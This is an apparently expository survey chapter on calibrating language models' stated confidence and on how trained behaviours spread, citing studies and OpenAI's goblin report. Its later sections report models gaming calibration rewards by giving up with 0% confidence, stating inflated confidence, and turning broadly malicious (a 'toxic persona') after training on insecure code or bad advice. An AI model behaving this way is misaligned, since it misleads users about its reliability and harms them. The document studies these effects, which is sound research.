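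## Calibrated statements of confidence

A model's confidence is easier to test when it is stated as a number than as a hedge such as "probably". If a model dates the Harrowmere school to 1874 and adds that it is 2% confident, a developer can collect many answers given at 2% confidence and check whether about 2% of them are right. A calibrated model passes this test at every level of confidence.

### Measuring calibration

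Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and it states 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

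The gap is 10 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 5%.

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if correct and 0.81 if wrong. The average here is 0.205.

Suppose a second model gives the same answers but states 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero because 70% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give this as a reason to report AUROC as well. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.62 for the first model and 0.5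 for the second, the same as guessing. The first model's Brier score is also better, but only slightly (0.205 against 0.21).

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean either the probability it gives to the words of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, or the number it writes when someone asks how sure it is. The written number is itself generated text, and a model can write "90%" after an answer to which it gave a probability of 40%.

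The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration concerns word probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in a subset of MMLU's exam questions. They closely matched how often each option was right before post-training, but matched much less well afterwards. The plot treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show which part caused the change.

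*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three models descended from Mistral 7B, using the distribution of meanings across each model's answers as its confidence. The base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version with SFT and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This may be because pre-training and SFT share a loss that favours calibrated probabilities, while DPO's loss does not.

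The reinforcement learning objective also does not tie the probability a model gives an answer to how often that answer is right. If a model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, a reward advantage of 2β for A, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, raises A to about 92% at the exact optimum, however often A is right. The same process made the earlier mixed choices between key and hammer firmer.

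Developers can repair some of this damage afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pre-trained model as a reference for correcting a post-trained model's confidence. On medical exam questions, the correction cut ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO, and from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o. However, this kind of correction only changes how a developer reads the model's confidence and leaves the model's responses to users unchanged.

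### Reward models that favour high numbers

Part of the problem with stated confidence lies in the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two supervised models, and a version of each with further preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. One version was trained with PPO and the other with DPO. The supervised models used a fairly wide range of numbers, while the preference-trained versions mostly chose high ones.

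To find the cause, they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer. They then gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was the good or the bad one in its pair. A policy can therefore raise its reward by stating a higher score without improving the answer. This bias resembles the penalty on hedged wording, but it applies to a number instead of a phrase.

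Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. The first retrains the reward model on copies with high and low numbers, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high}) - r(y_c,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low}) - r(y_r,\text{high})\big).$$

This teaches it to prefer the high number on a chosen answer y_c and the low number on a rejected answer y_r.

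The second remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the number s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, scores the bare answer as r̂, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of earlier ones. The policy then receives

$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

With an average of 0, an answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 1.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores −1, the rewards are −1.8 and −0.2, so stating 10% confidence gives the higher reward.

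These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| ECE by test | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO, adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 88.4% | 83.9% | 80.3% |
| SciQ | 9.3% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8% | 17.3% | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1% | 42.5% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| Object counting | 50.5% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 44.1% |
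| Professional knowledge | 43.1% | 40.8% | 38.5% | 33.2% |
| *Average AUROC* | *0.55* | *0.55* | *0.56* | *0.54* |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six tests, which seems to contradict the results so far. The CommonsenseQA figures suggest that ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, so average confidence must have risen from about 92.6% to 93.7%.

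Both remedies lowered the ECE on every test, but the values in the last row are barely above chance and barely differ between columns. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence on all answers, rather than specifically on the ones they got wrong.

Another weakness of the adjusted reward is that it is linear in s, so a policy that fully optimised it would always state 1 if the answer is likely to beat the average and 0 if it isn't, never an intermediate value such as 70%.

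### Why a squared penalty works

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so training does not favour stating p over any other number.

An obvious fix is to subtract the gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome. On average that gap is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + (1-2p)c,$$

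which is another straight line. With p = 0.3, the penalty is smallest at c = 0, so the model would do best to claim that it is certainly wrong.

Squaring the gap solves this. The expected reward becomes

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward, p². With p = 0.3, stating full confidence gives an average reward of 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40, stating 70% gives −0.07, and stating 30% gives 0.09.

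A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both proper. The reward here also encourages the model to choose the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p.

### Training with a calibration reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward. They proved that it favours both accuracy and calibration, and that the same holds for any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is large enough. This doesn't include the logarithmic loss, which is unbounded.

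Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, and trained it using GRPO with no supervised fine-tuning and no KL penalty. They prompted the model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs from a larger set. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

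| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six new tasks | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 37% | 46% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 7% | 24% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 3% | 21% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the correctness reward was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 37%, which implies that it stated close to 100% confidence on almost everything. Its stated confidence was therefore almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%), and accuracy on the new tasks was slightly higher, at 56.2% compared with 53.9% for the correctness reward.

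This is good evidence that a reward can teach calibration without demonstrations. The prompt supplied the format, and a base model can already write percentages, so the model learned when to use each percentage. The uncertainty analysis explains only a small part of the gain. Adding it to the prompt of the correctness-trained model lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 37% to 34%, while the calibration-trained model had an ECE of 9% even without it.

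The third row of the table shows that supervised learning can use the same information. The classifier in that row was a second copy of the language model, trained on the first model's answers and whether they were correct. It came close to the calibration reward on ECE but was clearly worse at ranking answers on the new tasks.

In a second set of runs on mathematics problems, the calibration reward and the classifier both reached an ECE of 10%. Damani and colleagues also tried a short supervised warm-up, in which the model imitated uncertainty analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 examples. This gave the lowest ECE, 8% on mathematics and 18% on other tasks, but accuracy on the other tasks fell from 50.9% without the warm-up to 43.8% with it.

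Even the successful runs left large calibration errors outside the training task, with an ECE of 21%. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

### Mixed results on new tasks

A test from 2026 found no such transfer. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on trivia questions and tested it on GSM8K's school mathematics. They kept the answers fixed and trained only the statement of uncertainty. One run used a Brier reward. The other used a target computed in advance for each question:

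1. Sample several answers from the model and measure how widely their meanings vary, using a form of entropy.
2. Convert that measure into a probability of error with a logistic curve, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.
3. Reward the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability.

| Training | ECE, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 32.2% | 0.54 |
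| None, with reasoning | 34.2% | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based target | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.67 |

On GSM8K, the Brier run was no better calibrated than the untrained model, and worse calibrated than the untrained model with reasoning. But it ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as the entropy run did. It had apparently learned which answers were doubtful but gave them the wrong confidence levels, perhaps because it carried over an overall level of confidence suited to trivia.

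The entropy-based reward uses the plain gap rather than its square, which works here because the target is a probability such as 0.3, not an outcome of 0 or 1. The target is also less noisy, since a single outcome gives little information about a question the model gets right 30% of the time. The result comes from one model and one unfamiliar test, so it shows that a Brier reward can fail to transfer but doesn't establish that it usually does.

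Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics and averaged the results over six other question sets. For Qwen3 8B, training for correctness alone raised the ECE from 34% to 48%, while Damani and colleagues' reward lowered it to 22%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same reward lowered the ECE from 49% to 20%, but AUROC only moved from 0.53 to 0.54. That model had learned to express less confidence on unfamiliar questions, but its stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

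Lee and Lee's own method asks for a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two numbers when the answer is correct and a high second number when the answer is wrong. On the new tasks it lowered the ECE further, to 17% for Qwen3 and 16% for Qwen2.5. Some of this may come from a built-in lean towards caution. If both penalties have the same weight λ, the answer confidence that maximises the expected reward is

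$$c = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\, p(1-p)},$$

which is always a little below p. With λ = 0.5, a model with an even chance of being right would do best to state 44%. That bias is useful as long as the model is overconfident to begin with.

Accuracy also fell by more than Damani and colleagues had found. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 59.5% of the mathematics questions right after training for correctness and 52.1% after training with the calibration reward. In theory the best policy loses no accuracy, so the drop must come from training that did not reach that policy.

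### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the formula can do much more harm. Without the term for correctness, an answer with probability p of being correct earns an expected reward of at most −p(1 − p), or −0.21 for p = 0.3. A model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn this. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources, where the hard questions lacked both relevant ones:

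| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the best expected reward from p² to p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model then earns more by giving up. For the logarithmic loss, the break-even point is about 0.65, which fits the larger drop in accuracy. Some of the trained models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

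A developer might want this behaviour as a form of abstention, but nobody had chosen a threshold of 0.5 or 0.65, and the model gave up on many questions it could have answered. The damage was also hard to predict. With the doubled penalty, accuracy barely changed on one mathematics dataset and fell to almost zero on another.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A safe scheme meets three conditions:

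- f rises with c, and g falls.
- Stating the true probability earns the most.
- The expected reward for an honest report rises with p, so a better answer always pays.

Such schemes turn out to be closely related to rewards for abstaining. Take a test that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only above a confidence of t. Treat a stated confidence of c as a decision to answer every version of the test with t below c, and to abstain on the rest. Adding up the rewards over all thresholds, with weights w(t), gives

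$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these come to 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Training a model to state its confidence is therefore like training it to abstain at every threshold at once, so the user can choose the threshold later.

The weights also determine whether a reward penalises overstated or understated confidence more heavily. The Brier reward penalises stating ten points too much and ten points too little equally. Other safe schemes penalise one more than the other, and the trained models mostly leaned in the direction the theory predicted. However, a reward can meet these conditions on incentives and still be hard to learn from. One safe scheme, which penalises confident errors especially heavily, cut accuracy on the easiest questions in a difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

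### Starting models that seldom state low confidence

Even a well-designed reward can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model sometimes states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of three recent models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%. This held for both right and wrong answers. Training therefore reinforces an answer of "30%" slowly, as it does a rare hedge, even when 30% is the model's honest estimate.

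They then trained Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model kept stating its confidence with a few high numbers. Its accuracy on one mathematics test was 39 percentage points lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that stated confidence clusters around a few values, and that right and wrong answers share these values even after training for calibration.

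Wang and colleagues address this by supplying demonstrations first. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%, which average 30% across all the answers. They balance the training set so that every level of confidence is equally common. They then use supervised training to teach the model the stated confidence for all answers, but the reasoning only for correct ones.

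This allows a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of training, since both depend on the same checks of the model's own answers:

| Training of Qwen3 8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 0.72 | 46.9% | 0.66 |
| Supervised only | 14.2% | 0.80 | 25.5% | 0.61 |
| Calibration reward only | 14.5% | 0.82 | 31.2% | 0.69 |
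| Supervised, then calibration reward | 8.6% | 0.86 | 18.2% | 0.71 |

Supervised training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) as much as reinforcement learning did, and reduced it more on other tasks. Reinforcement learning made the model better than supervised training did at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The difference was larger on other tasks, where supervised training left the model worse at this than it was at the start. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all four measures. The combination also beat reinforcement learning alone when the model could state only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, which is closer to an ordinary hedge.

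Some researchers have concluded that stated confidence is the wrong thing to train. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reads a confidence directly from the model's output distribution, so the calibration loss can adjust it by ordinary gradients instead of through a reward on sampled text. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward could state quite different confidences for the same answer in different samples.

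Yu and colleagues instead reward a correct answer for agreeing with the other answers in its group, and a wrong answer for disagreeing with them. A model trained this way should give different guesses about Harrowmere but repeat a date that it knows. The method then measures confidence by sampling eight answers. Confidence is 100% if they all have the same meaning and 50% if they split evenly between two meanings. Over four question sets, this method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE from 17.3% to 10.8%, compared with 16.3% for Damani and colleagues' reward. However, it requires several answers to each question, and the user never reads a statement of doubt.

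Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list several answers instead of one, with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The Brier penalty applies to each confidence. On a medical dataset, the model's three diagnoses included 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one at a time. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

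### Calibration with a learned reward model

All of this reinforcement learning relied on answer keys, except in Leng and colleagues' experiments. The results show that sampling and reward can teach a model to tie its stated confidence to whatever signal it has of its own accuracy, with few or no demonstrations, but not that rewards based on labellers' preferences would do the same.

A proper scoring rule calibrates the model to the grader's verdict, whatever that verdict is based on. Suppose a learned grader accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. A model with a 30% chance of being right then has a 65% chance of approval, so it maximizes its expected reward by stating 65% confidence. For the Harrowmere date, where its chance of being right is 2%, the same rule favours stating 51%. A developer who measured the ECE with the same grader would not detect this overconfidence.

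Better labellers would remove that error but not a second one. A labeller who knows that an answer is wrong will prefer "10% sure" to "70% sure", although 70% may have been the honest estimate. Such preferences can still produce calibration, but only if the scores meet Tan and colleagues' conditions. When a model states 90%, going one point higher must lower the score of a wrong answer nine times as much as it raises the score of a correct one. At 50%, the two changes must be equal in size. There is no reason to expect Bradley–Terry scores to follow those ratios.

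## How far a rewarded behaviour spreads beyond its training prompts

Because a model answers every prompt with the same parameters, rewarding abstention only on English questions about village history could change other answers too. The effects could spread in three ways:

- *To new topics.* The model also abstains on questions about chemistry.
- *To new languages or formats.* It abstains when the question about Harrowmere is in French, or when the user wants the answer in a table.
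- *To different behaviours.* It becomes readier to admit mistakes in its code, or it refuses more requests.

For a new topic, Δ has to rise on the chemistry questions as well. A higher abstention rate is not enough evidence, because a model can learn to say it doesn't know without learning when to say it. For a new language, the best test is to ask the same questions in translation, after checking how much of that language was in the training data. For a different behaviour, the test has to measure something that the grader never scored. All three tests need the same comparison runs as the clean test described earlier.

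### Instructions in French and questions about code

In an early case of such spread, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, the base model, responded with three more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list was for in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

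The data did include some other languages. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of some 110,000 prompts as English, though Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher. The rest covered at least 20 languages, including Spanish, French and Swahili. If the roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts had the same mix, between about 130 and 520 were not in English. The thirteen refusals in LIMA's demonstrations were enough to teach a model how to word a refusal, so a few hundred non-English prompts could have taught InstructGPT a lot.

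Ouyang and colleagues also qualified the finding. They picked the example prompts by hand and did not measure how often the behaviour occurred, and they noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. They compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 rather than with the supervised model, so the demonstrations alone might account for the improvement.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rise in ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", usually in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that most of them came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful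 language. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The system prompt didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Presumably mentioning a goblin counted as playful.

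The reward explains the goblins in Nerdy responses but not elsewhere, because OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt over training, and both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, with invented numbers, if goblins went from 1 in 100 responses to 4 in 100 with the prompt, they went from perhaps 1 in 10,000 to nearly 4 in 10,000 without it. This is roughly what would happen to a rare word if training raised its log-probability by a fixed amount regardless of the system prompt. The absolute increase was far larger in Nerdy responses, but the model had barely learned to restrict the change to them.

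The habit probably also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's answers as demonstrations for later training. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made goblins more common in sampled answers, some of those answers went into supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's demonstrations, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and the increase may have come largely from these demonstrations.

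The parallel rise during training is better evidence that the reward's effect spread directly. But OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, or how often goblins appeared in the demonstrations that came before the first increase. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt for its coding agent, Codex.

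Caveats could plausibly spread in the same way. If a developer rewarded them only under a medical app's system prompt, they might also become more common in answers about cooking.

### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Rewarding one behaviour can produce others that the grader never scored. In 2025, researchers including Owain Evans found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave in ways unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their demonstrations came from a language model, so the fine-tuned model might have learned broader tendencies from the text.

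Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues largely removed that possibility by using reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one of four areas: code, health, law or car maintenance. In other runs, the grader rewarded accurate answers. They then gave the models 44 unrelated prompts, such as asking what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

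Models rewarded for inaccurate answers gave them increasingly often as training went on. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues used the latest version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. These versions still showed significant misbehaviour in many areas. A single score per answer carries much less information than a written demonstration, which suggests that broad misbehaviour was already easy to reach from the starting model.

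Wang and colleagues also trained a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training, and it became substantially more misaligned than the version that had. In similar supervised experiments with GPT-4o, which used 6,000 examples of bad advice per area, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it writes the answers that the grader scores. The two sets of experiments used different models, though, so they can't show which method spreads misbehaviour further.

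Supervised training on harmless data can have unwanted effects too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on correct mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. The models got better at reasoning but complied with more harmful requests, often after writing justifications such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the same solutions came without the long reasoning.

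### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about the difference between the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images, trained it on two tasks, and then tested it with changed rules or pictures. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same model and used equal computation.

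| Change at test time | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, places as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, places as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Cities not seen in training | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

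(The figures for direction words are the share of correct steps; the others are success rates.)

In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and SFT reduced it. But the reward came from a checker rather than a learned reward model, and reinforcement learning needed some supervised training first. In the text version of the card game, every run that started from the base model failed because the model did not follow the required format. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a model with too much supervised training.

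Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and traced it to instructions that were identical in every training example. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT, a model told to answer "1" for up and "2" for down kept answering "up" and "down". When they scored those answers using the original commands, 93% of attempts succeeded, so the model had learned to play but was ignoring the new instructions.

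The remedy was to give the commands new random names in each example. Lin and colleagues also tried demonstrations that included reasoning. These are the success rates for their Qwen model on Sokoban:

| Training | Original commands | Renamed commands, average | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, answers only, varied commands | 91% | 88% | 9% |
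| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 10% |

With varied commands and reasoning, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on every measure here. However, the comparison slightly favours SFT, because the reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the task by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs may also have been weak, since a Llama model trained this way solved only 43% of puzzles like those in its training.

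How far SFT generalises also depends on the length of training. Ren and colleagues found that one pass over about 20,000 mathematics solutions brought little improvement on other subjects, as earlier studies had reported. With longer training, performance on several other tests first fell and then rose above its starting level. After eight passes, Qwen3 14B's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on coding problems from 37.5% to 55.1%. Weaker models gained much less and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful habits. The study shows that SFT can generalise, but it didn't include reinforcement learning for comparison, so it doesn't show whether SFT generalises equally well.

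Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning and SFT with more equal amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of more general problems. Reinforcement learning raised its average on those from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did as well on mathematics but worse on the general tests, though reinforcement learning had sampled eight answers per problem. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, and fully matched it when it also used some 98,000 answers with wrong results.

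Hou and colleagues attribute this to rare solution methods. They identified 138 methods in the sampled answers, many of them uncommon, and larger datasets contained more of the uncommon ones. Models trained on the larger datasets used these methods more often on new problems and solved more of them. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that SFT generalises to methods that are common enough in its data but fails on very rare ones, while reinforcement learning learns all the correct methods equally well.

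Their best SFT run generalised better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its data came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Like the Sokoban result, this shows that SFT can transfer behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, but not that SFT would have produced that behaviour without such data.

The original claim is therefore too strong. Much of the gap in these experiments came from unvarying prompts, short training or too little data. It is also unclear how much of this applies to abstention, because a wrong mathematics solution can contain useful steps, but a wrong factual answer such as "The school opened in 1874" offers little to learn from. In the experiments on abstention, SFT sometimes spread the behaviour too far rather than not far enough. For example, a Llama model trained to abstain on factual questions also declined most school mathematics problems.

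### Why behaviours spread

A rewarded behaviour may spread because different prompts share internal features. If a model represents "the user wants a story" similarly in French and English, training that strengthens the link from that feature to writing a story will work in both languages. If so, a behaviour should spread furthest to prompts that the model represents as similar, whether or not they look similar to a person. This explanation is consistent with the model that learned a general rule for switching tools, which covered even an obstacle on which it had never tried the switch.

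Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the idea in a much simpler setting. They trained 108 small agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then let each agent choose between pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent and usually followed features of the training goal, shape more than colour. Agents trained to seek one object and then another still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more and learned less about the new one. By analogy, a model that has already learned to hedge on obscure topics might keep relying on obscurity when a later reward favours hedging on questions it can't answer correctly. The analogy is loose, though, because these agents were small image-processing networks, not language models.

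Evans favours a second explanation, that training changes the character a model portrays. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans argued that someone who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be very odd, and rare in pre-training text. A generally malicious person is less odd. Suppose the model gives the first character a prior probability of one in a million and the second a probability of one in 10,000. If both would write the insecure code equally often, training on examples of it leaves the malicious character 100 times as likely as the other.

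This predicts that traits that go together in a person will spread together, even when the tasks are unrelated. The clearest support comes from a supervised experiment that Evans described to Qureshi. The team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless answers about topics such as favourite soups and composers, which together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then identified as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data contained no politics. Similarity between questions about soup and questions about territory can't easily explain this.

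Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. They found ten features that strongly controlled misbehaviour, the most important of which represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In the reinforcement learning runs, a new character, such as a "bad boy" persona, sometimes appeared in the reasoning of models rewarded for bad advice. The first two explanations therefore overlap, since a character can itself be a shared feature.

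Another of Evans's experiments suggests that a change in the model's character and similarity to the training task are both needed to explain the spread. The model was trained on recipes that were normal unless they included fish or seafood, in which case they also contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A change of character alone would have shown up on every topic, and similarity to the training task alone wouldn't have led from recipes to theft. The topic seems to have triggered the changed character, which then shaped how the model misbehaved.

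The increase in goblin mentions doesn't show whether the Nerdy reward made ChatGPT's default character more playful. If it did, jokes and wordplay should have increased too. OpenAI reports that mentions of other creatures increased, but gives no measure of general playfulness.

A third explanation is that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities because it changes the model less than SFT does. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to their starting point than those trained with SFT, and forgot less or transferred better. If this explanation is right, SFT should generalise about as well when it keeps the model equally close to its starting point.

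Lin and colleagues tested whether distance from the base model was the explanation by adding penalties to SFT for moving away from that model. The penalties helped with renamed commands, but less than varying the commands did, and they sometimes slightly worsened performance on the original or harder puzzles. Distance is therefore at most part of the explanation. Ren and colleagues' results also conflict with a simple version of the distance explanation, because reasoning in other subjects improved with more training.

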